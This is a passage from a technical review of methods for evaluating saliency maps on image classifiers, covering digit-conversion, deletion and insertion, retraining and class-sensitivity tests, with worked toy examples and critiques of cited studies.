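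With enough images, a comparison can be reliable even if the spread is wide, because the uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images. With 100 images, every method's lead over random pixels would be too large to attribute to chance. The gap of 4.67 between the two versions of FullGrad would be clear with 1,000 images but not with 100. Confirming the gap of 1.01 between the best method and the plain gradient would take about 2,500 images, and the MNIST test set has only about 1,000 images of the digit 8.

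These estimates assume that the results for each method are independent. But some 8s are probably easier to convert than others whichever method picks the pixels, so comparing two methods image by image could detect much smaller differences. That comparison requires per-image results, and the table gives only averages and spreads. These support the conclusion that the maps identify something random choice does not, and they suggest that signs matter, but they do not establish an order among the top three methods.

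The random baseline is also easy to beat. If the program picks 157 pixels from anywhere in the image, only about 32 of them will have ink in a typical digit, and blackening the others changes nothing. A map that only traced the strokes would mark far more ink. Choosing random pixels from the strokes would be a better control, because it would test whether a method distinguishes one stroke from another.

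Srinivas and Fleuret warn that the best version depends on the test. When they erased the least important pixels of MNIST digits and measured how little the output changed, integrated gradients performed best, and FullGrad did better with absolute values than without them.

### Keeping the marked pixels and changing the rest

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *c-Eval*, propose roughly the opposite test. They hold the marked pixels fixed and look for the smallest change to the other pixels that gives the image a different label. If the marked pixels matter, this change should be large. They measure its size as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. To compare images, they divide this by the size of the smallest change that gives a different label when no pixels are fixed.

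In the four-part example, with values between 0 and 1, the smallest change that makes the scores for 8 and 3 equal weakens the left arcs by 0.4 and fills in the extra stroke to 0.4. Its size is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. If the left arcs are held fixed, the extra stroke must be filled in to 0.8, so their ratio is 0.8 / 0.57, or about 1.4. Holding the right arcs fixed does not affect the size of the smallest change, so their ratio is 1.

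Fixing the blank where the extra stroke would go also gives 1.4. Marking an important gap therefore improves a map's score on this measure, but not on the conversion test, where erasing a pixel that is already black has no effect.

Vu and colleagues applied the measure to eight methods on 1,000 MNIST images, keeping the top 10 percent of pixels from each map. SHAP scored exceptionally high, although its maps did not look better than the others. On a handwritten 4, it was the only method to mark the black area between the two upper strokes, where they argue that ink would change the prediction. The distances are approximate because finding the smallest change is slow, so they used faster attacks that find a somewhat larger one. But the methods ranked in a similar order with two attacks and on two classifiers.

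Vu and colleagues then compared their rankings of six methods with those from Shrikumar and colleagues' conversion test, using images labelled 4, 8 and 9. The rankings agreed except for DeepLIFT's position on the 4s and 8s. Vu and colleagues take this as support for their measure. But the exception is important because DeepLIFT won the original test, so the two measures rank different methods first on the digit most of these studies use.

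There is no strong reason to expect the two measures to agree completely, because the conversion test has a named target, while c-Eval counts any new label as a change. Agreement would also be limited evidence for either measure. Vu and colleagues treat the earlier rankings as the true order of quality, but nobody had established that the conversion test ranks methods correctly.

### Turning a 1 into a 7

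Most handwritten 1s cannot become 7s by losing ink, so Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, copied pixels from a 7 into a 1. The two images differed noticeably in 109 pixels. They copied these over one at a time and, after each edit, recorded the probability that a network with 99.7 percent accuracy assigned to the digit 7. The methods differ only in the order in which they change these 109 pixels.

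Their method divides the change in the network's score among the pixels. It splits each pixel's change into ten small steps and computes Shapley values for the steps, so a pixel's credit can reflect when its effect appears during the change from the 1 to the 7. The ordinary Shapley version treats each pixel's change as a single step. Equal Surplus, which takes less computation, gives each pixel the effect it has when changed alone, plus an equal share of the remaining change in score. Of the two simple baselines, one changes the pixels with the largest difference in brightness first, and the other changes pixels in random order.

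| Order of edits | Edits to reach 50% | Edits to reach 90% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with small steps | 4 | 6 | 0.893 |
| Ordinary Shapley values | 5 | 6 | 0.892 |
| Equal Surplus | 5 | 7 | 0.876 |
| Largest difference in brightness | 14 | 21 | 0.582 |
| Random (average of 200 orders) | not given | not given | 0.109 |

The area under the curve summarises the probability of a 7 over the whole sequence of edits, and a higher value means the probability rose sooner.

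All three rules that use the network did much better than the brightness rule, which doesn't use it. The three differ by at most one edit, and these differences come from a single pair of images. Belahcen and Mussard acknowledge that the gap between the two Shapley versions is small. Equal Surplus ranks pixels by their separate effects, so its result suggests that interactions between pixels mattered little for the order in this case.

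The Shapley methods also had an advantage over a general-purpose map. They computed their scores by testing mixtures of the same two images, and the test then measured the network's response to more such mixtures. The test shows that the scores can be used to find an efficient sequence of edits, but not how well they explain the original 1 to someone who has no particular 7 in mind.

Changing just four pixels, about half a percent of the image, brought the probability of a 7 to 50 percent. Four pixels are hardly enough to draw the top bar of a 7, so the partly edited images may have worked more like adversarial examples, even though every new value came from a real digit.

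### Which digits can the test convert?

According to Vu and colleagues, the original study converted 8 to 3, 8 to 6, 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. In each case, removing part of the original digit can leave something like the target. The 8 and the 3 are an especially good pair for this, since Ellinson and colleagues tell them apart by the left arcs.

The reverse conversion, from 3 to 8, fails because erasing pixels cannot add the left arcs that an 8 needs. In the four-part example, the 3 with the right arcs, the bar and the extra stroke has logits of 6 for the 3 and 0 for the 8. The program would erase the extra stroke, which contributes 5 to the margin of 3 over 8, and then the right arcs, which contribute 1. Only the bar would remain, with a logit of 1 for both classes.

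A method that finds such places does not score higher for it. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) reports that the top pixels chosen by C-Shapley lay around and inside the digits, and describes them as the pixels that could form a digit of the opposite class. Setting these pixels to black would change nothing where they were already black. Copying pixels from a real example of the target digit, as Belahcen and Mussard did, avoids this problem but requires choosing the example.

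### What does a change in log-odds show?

Erasing pixels one by one can leave an 8 with ragged edges or broken strokes, unlike any digit in the training data. The network may then favour the 3 because of this damage rather than because the missing ink was its evidence for an 8. Srinivas and Fleuret found this a serious problem with photographs, where blackening random pixels changed the output about as much as blackening the pixels that several methods had marked. It is probably less serious on MNIST, where the background is black and erased pixels look like part of it. One could check this by running a second network on the erased images, as Hvilshøj and colleagues did with counterfactual images.

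How the erased image looks to people is a less reliable check. Schwab and Karlen say that if the scores are accurate, the image should look more like a 3 than an 8. This is true if the network relies on the same strokes as people do. If it relies on something else, a faithful map would mark that, and erasing it could change the network's classification while the image still looked like an 8.

A large change in log-odds also need not change the label. If the margin falls from 20 to 5, the change of 15 is larger than any average in Srinivas and Fleuret's table, but the network still assigns the 8 about 150 times the probability of the 3. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that 94 percent of MNIST images kept their label when the top 10 percent of attributions were removed, and 81 percent kept it when the top 20 percent were removed. Those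 figures count any change of label, so at most 19 percent of images turned into one particular digit.

The label can also change to the wrong digit. Suppose the target for the four-part 8 is the 0 from the earlier example. The contrastive map is (0, 1, 4, 0), so the program erases the left arcs and the bar. The margin of 8 over 0 falls from 5 to 0, but the network labels the image a 3, because only the right arcs remain and they give logits of 2 for the 8, 2 for the 0 and 3 for the 3. Counting how many erased images get the target label, as well as measuring the change in log-odds, would reveal such cases.

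## Do deletion and insertion tests rank the methods reliably?

The digit-conversion test works only for pairs of digits where erasing part of one can produce the other. Most studies use a more general test that needs no target class. A program deletes pixels in the order given by a saliency map and records how the score of the predicted class changes. The test has several settings, and changing one of them can change which method ranks highest.

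### Deletion and insertion curves

In pixel flipping, an early version of the test for digits, the program switches pixels between black and white, one at a time. A deletion curve generalises this. The program replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a neutral fill, then the next highest, and plots the class's score after each step. If the map found the pixels that matter, the score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a good map gives a large area. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, write the insertion area as an average,

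AUC = (1/d) Σ c(i),

where d is the number of pixels and c(i) is the score with the top i pixels present. Many papers report the insertion area minus the deletion area.

Deletion usually runs "most relevant first", but it can also run "least relevant first", in which case a good map keeps the score high for as long as possible. The two orders treat redundancy differently. If either of two strokes is enough for the label and a map marks only one of them, deleting the marked stroke first barely lowers the score. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, prefer least relevant first for this reason.

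The four-part digit gives a short deletion curve. The classes are 8 and 3, and deleting a part sets it to black. The contrastive map ranks the left arcs first and the right arcs last, with the middle bar and the blank tied between them. The pointwise map for 8 ranks the right arcs second. The third map, which is deliberately bad, ranks the irrelevant middle bar first.

| Order of deletion | p(8) after 1 part | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Average p(8) | Average logit for 8 |
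|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: left, bar, blank, right | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.75 |
| Pointwise: left, right, bar, blank | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Bad: bar, left, right, blank | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.75 |

A lower average is better. The contrastive map has the lowest average when the score is the probability of 8, but the pointwise map has the lowest when the score is the logit for 8, where the contrastive map does no better than the bad map. The two scores rank the maps differently because deleting the right-hand arcs lowers the logit for 8 but raises its probability.

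The step size also affects the scores. If the program deletes two parts at a time, it records only the second and fourth values. The bad map then averages 0.38, the same as the contrastive map, and beats the pointwise map's 0.50, because the larger step skips the values that would show its mistake. Ranking the contrastive map by absolute value moves the right arcs up to second place, which raises its average from 0.33 to 0.44.

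The fill color can reverse the result of a deletion test. Painting the left arcs white changes nothing because they are already white, while painting the blank white draws the extra stroke and turns the 8 into a 3. A map that marks the blank therefore scores better than one that marks the left arcs, and the order reverses with a black fill.

### The fill in a real test

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect of the fill on a transformer network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They made deletion curves for 116 test scans with four kinds of removal. Three replaced patches of the scan with a fixed intensity, and the fourth, attention masking, prevented the network from using the patches. Attention masking is possible in a transformer because it processes an image as separate patches. The table gives the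 average area under the curve for a random order and three of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout traces the network's attention weights through its layers and scales them by the class's gradients.

| Order | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
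| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The results of Poolpol and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the fill. The same two methods lead in every column, and their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap each time, so their changes in order may be chance. The fill much more clearly affects whether the test can distinguish the methods. With black, every method scores within about 0.01 of random deletion. HiResCAM looks slightly worse than random with that fill, but is clearly better than random with attention masking. The "black" was far darker than anything in the scans, so the network probably reacted to the strange patches wherever they appeared.

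The study also found that the test favours maps made for a particular class. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes raised its area with attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. The researchers infer that part of a class-specific method's advantage comes from making its map for the class that the test measures. The network classified only 57 percent of the scans correctly, so the ranking may not carry over to better models. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a map should describe the network whether or not its prediction is right.

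### Testing the signs

If the signs on a map are right, deleting positive pixels should lower the class's score and deleting negative pixels should raise it. Tongloy and Jomtarak tested both predictions in *Seeing Why* (2026), using a simulated classifier that processes images with light. They chose this design because each class's measured probability, minus the share it would get with no information, splits exactly into contributions from the encoded pixel values. They tested a single trained model on 300 colour photographs in ten classes, and deleted each pixel by replacing it with the photograph's average colour.

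The model classified 73.0 percent of the intact photographs correctly. Deleting the 5 percent of pixels with the most positive evidence for the true class cut accuracy to 8.7 percent, while deleting the most negative 5 percent raised it to 97.3 percent. Accuracy was 70.6 percent after random deletion and 55.0 percent after deleting the brightest pixels, so removing strong inputs in general does not explain the large drop.

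The rise to 97.3 percent shows that most of the wrong answers depended on a small amount of evidence against the right class. It does not offer a way to improve the classifier, because the program needs the true label to choose the pixels. Tongloy and Jomtarak therefore repeated the test with the evidence for the model's own answer, which needs no label. Deleting the top 5 percent of pixels left only 9.3 percent of the answers unchanged, while deleting the most negative pixels never changed an answer.

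Gradient times input left 9.0 percent accuracy and deleting each pixel separately to measure its effect left 9.3 percent, practically the same as the new maps. The exact division of the probability therefore does not explain why the new maps did well in the test. For this model, gradient times input is exactly twice the evidence if the total light reaching the camera stays fixed, so it has to do well. Plain gradients left 65.0 percent. The test is also close to the maps' own definition, since both measure from the average colour. Tongloy and Jomtarak call their results on these photographs exploratory because they chose how to crop the images after looking at maps of test images.

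Many deletion tests rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Murphy and Shrestha ran the test with signed and with absolute values on 1,000 ImageNet photographs to evaluate Reveal-IG, their version of integrated gradients that starts from noise. The table shows the insertion area minus the deletion area for ResNet-50, where higher is better. Blur-IG follows a path from a blurred image to a sharp one, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

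| Method | Ranked by absolute value | Ranked by positive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blur-IG | 0.199 | 0.085 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 |

Blur-IG fell from first of eight methods to fifth, and SmoothGrad from fourth to seventh. Blur-IG's lead over Reveal-IG in the first column is within the margin of error, but the gap of 0.149 in the second is not. On a second network, a vision transformer, Reveal-IG ranked first and Blur-IG second in both rankings, so the size of the change depends on the network. Murphy and Shrestha, who were testing their own method, conclude that its main advantage is in assigning signs. Their comparison also shows how much the other methods' results depend on a single line of the test's code.

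They also checked whether the sum of the scores in a random set of pixels predicts how much removing that set changes the logit. Reveal-IG had the highest correlation on both networks, but it was only about 0.08. A map can therefore identify good pixels to delete first even when its scores poorly predict the effect of deleting an arbitrary group.

Even a correct negative sign can look like a mistake. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, prove that a feature can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability. Suppose a stroke adds a to the logit for 8 and bₛ to the logit of each rival class s. It multiplies the odds of an 8 against all the rivals together by

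exp(a) / E[exp(bₛ)],

where E is the average over the rivals, weighted by their probabilities without the stroke. If a is positive but exp(a) is smaller than this average, the stroke gets a positive score on a map of the logit and a negative one on a map of the probability. Cai and colleagues call it a "weak positive contributor". The right arcs of the four-part digit are an example, with a = 2 and b = 3.

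With ten classes, the same stroke can raise the probability of an 8 in one image and lower it in another. Suppose a stroke adds 1 to the logit for class 8, 3 to the logit for class 3, and nothing to the others. If class 3 has 80 percent of the rival classes' combined probability, the probability-weighted average of exp(logit change) over the rivals is about 16.3. This is above exp(1) ≈ 2.7, the value for class 8, so the stroke lowers the probability of an 8. If class 3 has only 5 percent, the average is about 2.0 and the stroke raises it. A negative region on top of the digit is therefore not evidence of a bad map.

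### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to keep a network's accuracy from dropping just because it wasn't trained on images with deleted patches. ROAR deletes the top-scoring pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the modified training images. If the new network is still accurate, the deleted pixels were not essential. They found that many popular methods did no better than random deletion.

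Cai and colleagues got the same result on MNIST and two sets of colour photographs. With 90 percent of the pixels deleted, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all looked worse than random. They attribute this largely to the signs of the scores. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels first leaves those with the most negative scores, which often lie on the object and carry a lot of information about it. The new network learns to use them, so ROAR penalises a map for correctly ranking strong opposing evidence last.

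The proposed remedy is to keep the top-scoring pixels, delete the rest and retrain. In this version, a good map gives high accuracy. Integrated gradients came first on all three datasets. A variant that retrains only the network's last layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the usual training time, is about 100 times faster.

Integrated gradients wins on the new test, and Cai and colleagues count this in the test's favour because theory led them to expect it. This reasoning is partly circular, since the test is meant to find out whether such expectations hold. The expectation also failed in one of their own experiments, where integrated gradients was almost indistinguishable from random deletion on a transformer trained on ImageNet.

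Retraining has a more basic problem when the map depends on the class. Tongloy and Jomtarak retrained their classifier on photographs from which they had deleted the strongest evidence for the true class. Accuracy was 66.2 percent with 10 percent of the pixels deleted and 70.0 percent with 70 percent deleted, close to the 72.3 percent for intact photographs. With random deletion, accuracy fell from 71.7 to 65.6 percent over the same range. The retrained network could apparently identify the class from the shape of the deleted regions. A linear classifier given only the locations of the missing pixels named the right class 90 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 11 percent for random deletion, which is chance.

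Retraining cannot rank class-specific maps in this setting, because a map that depends more closely on the class also leaks more of the label. Keeping pixels seems to have the same problem. If a program keeps only the strokes that favour an 8, their positions may identify the digit even if their brightness carries no further information.

ROAD (remove and debias), a later test by Rong and colleagues, fills the removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, which makes the holes harder to see and avoids retraining. Cai and colleagues object that most attribution methods score the change from a particular reference, so a test with a different fill judges them on a change they did not score.

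### When the criteria disagree

Which of two maps is better can depend on which reasonable criterion is used, even when the fill, step size and treatment of signs are the same. Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 1 if strokes b and c are both present, 0.8 if at least one of them is missing but stroke a is present, and 0 otherwise. An image with all three strokes therefore scores 1. One map ranks the strokes a, b, c, and another ranks them b, a, c.

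| Criterion | a, b, c | b, a, c | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.60 | a, b, c |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.27 | b, a, c |
| Score lost when only the top stroke stays | 0.2 | 1 | a, b, c |
| Score lost when only the top stroke goes | 0 | 0.2 | b, a, c |

Researchers call the quantity in the third row sufficiency, where a smaller loss is better, and the one in the fourth comprehensiveness, where a larger loss is better. A third criterion, infidelity, compares the sizes of the scores with the changes they predict. If φ is the map, s the classifier's score and I a random change subtracted from the image x, infidelity is the average of

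(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

Doubling every score on a map leaves its deletion curve exactly as it was but can make its infidelity much worse.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of these three criteria can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the criteria can disagree without any measurement error, because "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model, and each criterion assumes a different claim. The choice of criterion then has to depend on the explanation's purpose, which they illustrate with the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants. Their paper is conceptual, but the argument applies well to digits. Sufficiency suits someone who wants to know which strokes are enough for the model to predict an 8, while comprehensiveness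 is better for finding the strokes that the prediction needs.

Møller and colleagues optimise the curves directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels of any image. At each training step, the program picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels and fills the rest with black, blur or noise. Training adjusts the ranking network so that the classifier gives the altered image a higher probability for its original label. Averaging over random values of k approximates the area under the curve.

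Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs for each classifier and tested on 1,000 others. Its insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE, which covers the image with random masks, and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It ranked first on three classifiers but fifth on the fourth, VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. On one classifier, changing the fill from black to blur lowered Ra-NEM's score from 0.466 to 0.261, but it stayed ahead of RISE and integrated gradients with every fill tested.

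A good test score is weaker evidence for a method that was trained on that test. Cai and colleagues cite Wang and Wang (2024), who point out that a deletion sequence can maximise the change in the prediction without explaining the model. Fong and Vedaldi's search had this problem when it found swirls on a cup that lowered the score. Ra-NEM has less freedom than a search on a single image, because it has to predict the ranking for photographs it has never seen. It also did well on two checks that it had not trained on directly. Its maps changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. On a ResNet50, deleting an average of 16.8 percent of the pixels in Ra-NEM's order changed the label, compared with 24.2 percent for RISE.

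A high score for Ra-NEM therefore means that the classifier responds to the marked pixels under those fills. The tests use only the order of the pixels' values, so a high score doesn't show that the values measure contributions. There may also be no single order that is best at every size. In the example with three strokes, the best single stroke is a but the best pair is b and c, so no ranking gives the best choice at both sizes.

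### Models with a known answer

One way to avoid these disputes is to build a model whose correct attributions are already known. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand, each with a single type of behaviour, and compared each method's scores with the correct ones. The table shows the mean squared errors, which are comparable only within a row.

| Behaviour | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley values | Kernel SHAP |
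|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 |
| One input switches another's weight | 0 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.128 |
| An input of zero matters | 11.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical OR | 3.29 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.352 |

No method scores best in every row. Gradient times input fails badly when an input of zero matters, because multiplying the gradient by zero gives that input a score of zero. For the same reason, it cannot mark a blank pixel in an image of a digit as important.

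Lee and colleagues derived the correct answers by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, so the answers also depend on that choice. In the second row, the Shapley values probably score worse because they give the switch a share of the credit, while the official answer gives it all to the input whose weight changes. This is a disagreement about how to divide credit, like the earlier one about the minimum of two inputs, and not clearly an error.

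Another of their tests, which measures scores wrongly assigned to irrelevant inputs, shows why the choice between logits and probabilities matters. An input that adds the same amount to every class's logit, like the middle bar in the four-part digit, should get no credit. DeepLIFT in the Captum library had an error of 62.9 when it explained the softmax output and 0.99 when it explained the logits. The error was zero when it explained the logits with the adjustment that Shrikumar and colleagues recommend, which subtracts the average over the classes. Captum had mistakenly applied that adjustment to the softmax output instead of the logits, so anyone who ran a benchmark with the default code would have attributed the resulting error to DeepLIFT.

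Schwenke and Atzmueller tested saliency methods on networks trained on data with known logic. Their ANDOR datasets combine AND, OR and exclusive-OR gates (true if exactly one input is true), with some inputs that never affect the answer. A map fails on an example if it scores an input needed for the answer below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. Among networks with perfect test accuracy, integrated gradients failed on about 25 percent of examples, DeepLIFT on 27 percent, Kernel SHAP on 40 percent and Grad-CAM on 49 percent. Exclusive-OR gates were hard for all 14 methods.

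Schwenke and Atzmueller also tried three treatments of negative scores. Taking absolute values worked best for integrated gradients, setting negative scores to zero worked best for DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP, and leaving the scores unchanged worked best for Grad-CAM. A benchmark that applies one rule to every method will therefore disadvantage some of them. Schwenke and Atzmueller used the best rule for each method, so these failure rates are, if anything, too low.

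They also used their data to measure how much information leaks through a mask. They removed the low-scoring inputs, retrained the networks, and compared the networks' accuracy with that of the best guess the remaining inputs allow. The two differed by 4 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the method, and on the more complex datasets the networks did better than guessing could explain. They must have learned something from which inputs were missing, as in the optical classifier.

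However, the logic of the data doesn't show how a trained network computes its answer. The formula fixes the output only where every input has one of the permitted values, such as −1 or 1. Integrated gradients also uses the values in between, where two networks with perfect accuracy can behave differently. Some of its apparent failures may therefore accurately reflect what a particular network does there.

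## Does the map change when the class in question changes?

Deletion tests usually track the score for one class, so a map can do well on them even if it would look the same for every other class. A direct check is to make two maps of one image, for example one for "8" and one for "3". If each map shows the evidence for its own class, the two should differ wherever that evidence differs. Researchers call this class sensitivity. Unlike the randomisation tests, which change the network, this check changes only the class.

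The measured change depends on how we compare the maps. The pointwise maps of the four-part digit are (2, 3, 1, 0) for the 8 and (3, −2, 1, 0) for the 3. The highest-scoring part is the left arcs for the 8 and the right arcs for the 3, so one-part masks don't overlap. Two-part masks share the right arcs, a 50 percent overlap. If we rank by absolute value, both two-part masks contain the left and right arcs and overlap completely, although the left arcs support the 8 and oppose the 3.

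### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Much of the research on class sensitivity concerns class activation maps (CAMs), which are built from the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer. Each feature map records where the network found a pattern it has learned. In the original method, the network averages each feature map, multiplies each average by a class's weight for that map, and adds the results to get the class's logit. The CAM multiplies the feature maps themselves by the same weights and adds them up, which shows where in the image the logit comes from.

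Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended this to networks that don't end in such a simple layer. They replace the weight of feature map k with the average gradient of the class's logit z over its Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂z/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and the map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The ReLU removes evidence against the class. For a VGG network, the map has only 14 by 14 cells, and the program enlarges it to the size of the image.

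In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "dog" covers the dog, while guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for both. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers a map for one of two objects in a photograph and asked which object it was for. They were right 44.4 percent of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.2 percent with guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM. Guessing would be right half the time, so 61.2 percent is a modest success. Because the two objects were in different places, the study can't show whether Grad-CAM separates two labels for the same object, which is necessary to answer a question like "why 8 rather than 3?"

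### The overlap between the two likeliest classes

*CASE*, first posted in June 2025 and since revised, tests the harder case of a network's two most probable classes. For each correctly classified photograph, the researchers made a saliency map for each of the two classes, kept the top 5 percent of pixels in each map, and calculated what share of the pixels the two masks had in common. Random masks would overlap by about 5 percent.

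They then applied a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which subtracts 50 percent from every overlap, ranks the differences by size, and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. A small p-value is evidence that the median overlap was below 50 percent, while a p-value near 1 means the overlaps tended to be above 50 percent.

The test covered Grad-CAM and four of its variants. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM weight individual cells of the feature maps. ScoreCAM measures how a class's score changes when the image shows only the area that a feature map marks, and AblationCAM measures how the score changes when a feature map is removed from the network. The ImageNet p-values in the table come from 1,000 photographs per network, minus any misclassified ones.

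| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| ScoreCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| AblationCAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| CASE, the paper's own method | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

All five existing methods passed on DenseNet, but they passed in only 5 of the 15 other combinations of method and network. For the second dataset, CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, *CASE* reports results only for DenseNet. The researchers trained that network five times from different random starting points, and every method passed each time.

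DenseNet's good results depended on the layer the researchers used. When they took the feature maps from the network's final normalisation layer instead, the p-values for Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and AblationCAM rose to 1, and only ScoreCAM and CASE still passed. They attribute this to sparsity, because fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class in the original layer, compared with about 1,000 in the normalisation layer. But the original layer supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach DenseNet-201's classifier. Maps made from it may differ between classes because they leave out most of what the classes have in common.

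A pass also doesn't show that the two maps differ much or in a meaningful way. An overlap of 45 percent would pass with enough images, and so would two maps of pure noise. ScoreCAM passed on ResNet, yet the paper's example pictures for that network include pairs of ScoreCAM masks that look identical or are blank. A nearly blank map has no meaningful top 5 percent, which may have lowered the measured overlap. ResNet's last feature maps are 7 by 7, so the top 5 percent of the image equals the area of about two and a half cells, and the result depends largely on whether both maps peak in the same spot.

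### Removing what confused classes share

The CASE method starts from g, the gradient of the target class's logit with respect to the feature maps. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target on held-out images, and averages their gradients to get h. It then removes the part of g that lies in the direction of h:

g′ = g − [(g · h) / (h · h)] × h.

The rest is similar to Grad-CAM, with g′ in place of g. If g and h pointed in the same direction, g′ would be zero, but in the 4,774 maps checked, g′ was never shorter than a ten-thousandth of g. Using 1, 5 or 10 contrast classes instead of 3 made little difference.

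CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, partly because of its formula. Suppose two classes are each other's only contrast class and their gradients have a cosine similarity of c. After CASE removes from each gradient its component along the other, their similarity is −c, so more similar classes get more opposed maps. Averaging over three contrast classes weakens this effect, but a low overlap is still less informative for CASE than for a method that wasn't designed to produce one.

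Removing a direction is also different from subtracting the foil's map. In the four-part example, with the 3 as the only contrast class, g · h is −5, so CASE adds some of the 3's weights instead of subtracting them. Its map becomes (2.8, 2.4, 1.3, 0), which ranks the right arcs first although they favour the 3. If we add 10 to the middle bar's weight in both classes, no probability changes, but the CASE map becomes (−0.5, 4.7, 1.8, 0). The contrastive map is (−1, 5, 0, 0) before and after the change. Classes that a network often confuses probably have more similar gradients than this invented pair, so CASE may rarely add when it should subtract, but its map would still depend on an amount common to all classes.

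The researchers also masked the top 5 percent of pixels and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |
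| AblationCAM | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |

CASE did significantly better than LayerCAM and AblationCAM on ConvNeXt, and significantly worse than LayerCAM and ScoreCAM on VGG. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ as beating CASE on VGG, but its table shows the opposite. None of the differences on DenseNet and ResNet were significant. CASE therefore finds pixels that matter about as much to the predicted class as those found by other methods. Testing whether they matter more to the choice between the two classes would require measuring the second class's probability as well.

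### When should two maps overlap?

Two pointwise maps can overlap heavily and both be correct. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Finer-CAM* why this happens with similar classes. If a network averages its final feature maps and feeds the averages to one linear layer, Grad-CAM weights each feature map in proportion to the class's weight for it in that layer. Classes with similar weights therefore get similar maps. For example, the blue grosbeak and the grandala are blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. The blue body raises the logits of both classes, so it belongs on both maps.

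The same is true of the right arcs and the middle bar of the invented 8, which support both digits. Overlap is a fault in a pointwise map only if the network uses different evidence for the two classes and the map doesn't show it. *CASE* proposes that maps for "airplane" and "barbell" should differ more than maps for "terrier" and "poodle", but its test applies the same 50 percent limit to every pair. Xie and colleagues, who developed the two-stage contrastive method CWOX, considered using heatmap overlap to decide which labels compete for the same object, but gave up the idea because they couldn't find a threshold that suited all images.

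In their example of a screwdriver, GoogLeNet gave the photograph a probability of 0.49 for "screwdriver" and 0.38 for "syringe", and the two Grad-CAM maps were almost identical. From this overlap, a user can see that the network based both labels on the same object, but not what favoured either label. The contrastive maps showed the difference, marking the handle for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe".

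Low overlap between two contrastive maps doesn't show that either map is right. The map for "8 rather than 3" is the exact negative of the map for "3 rather than 8", so their positive regions never overlap, even in an untrained network. Judging such maps requires changing the marked pixels and checking how the scores for both classes change.

### Measures that include the foil

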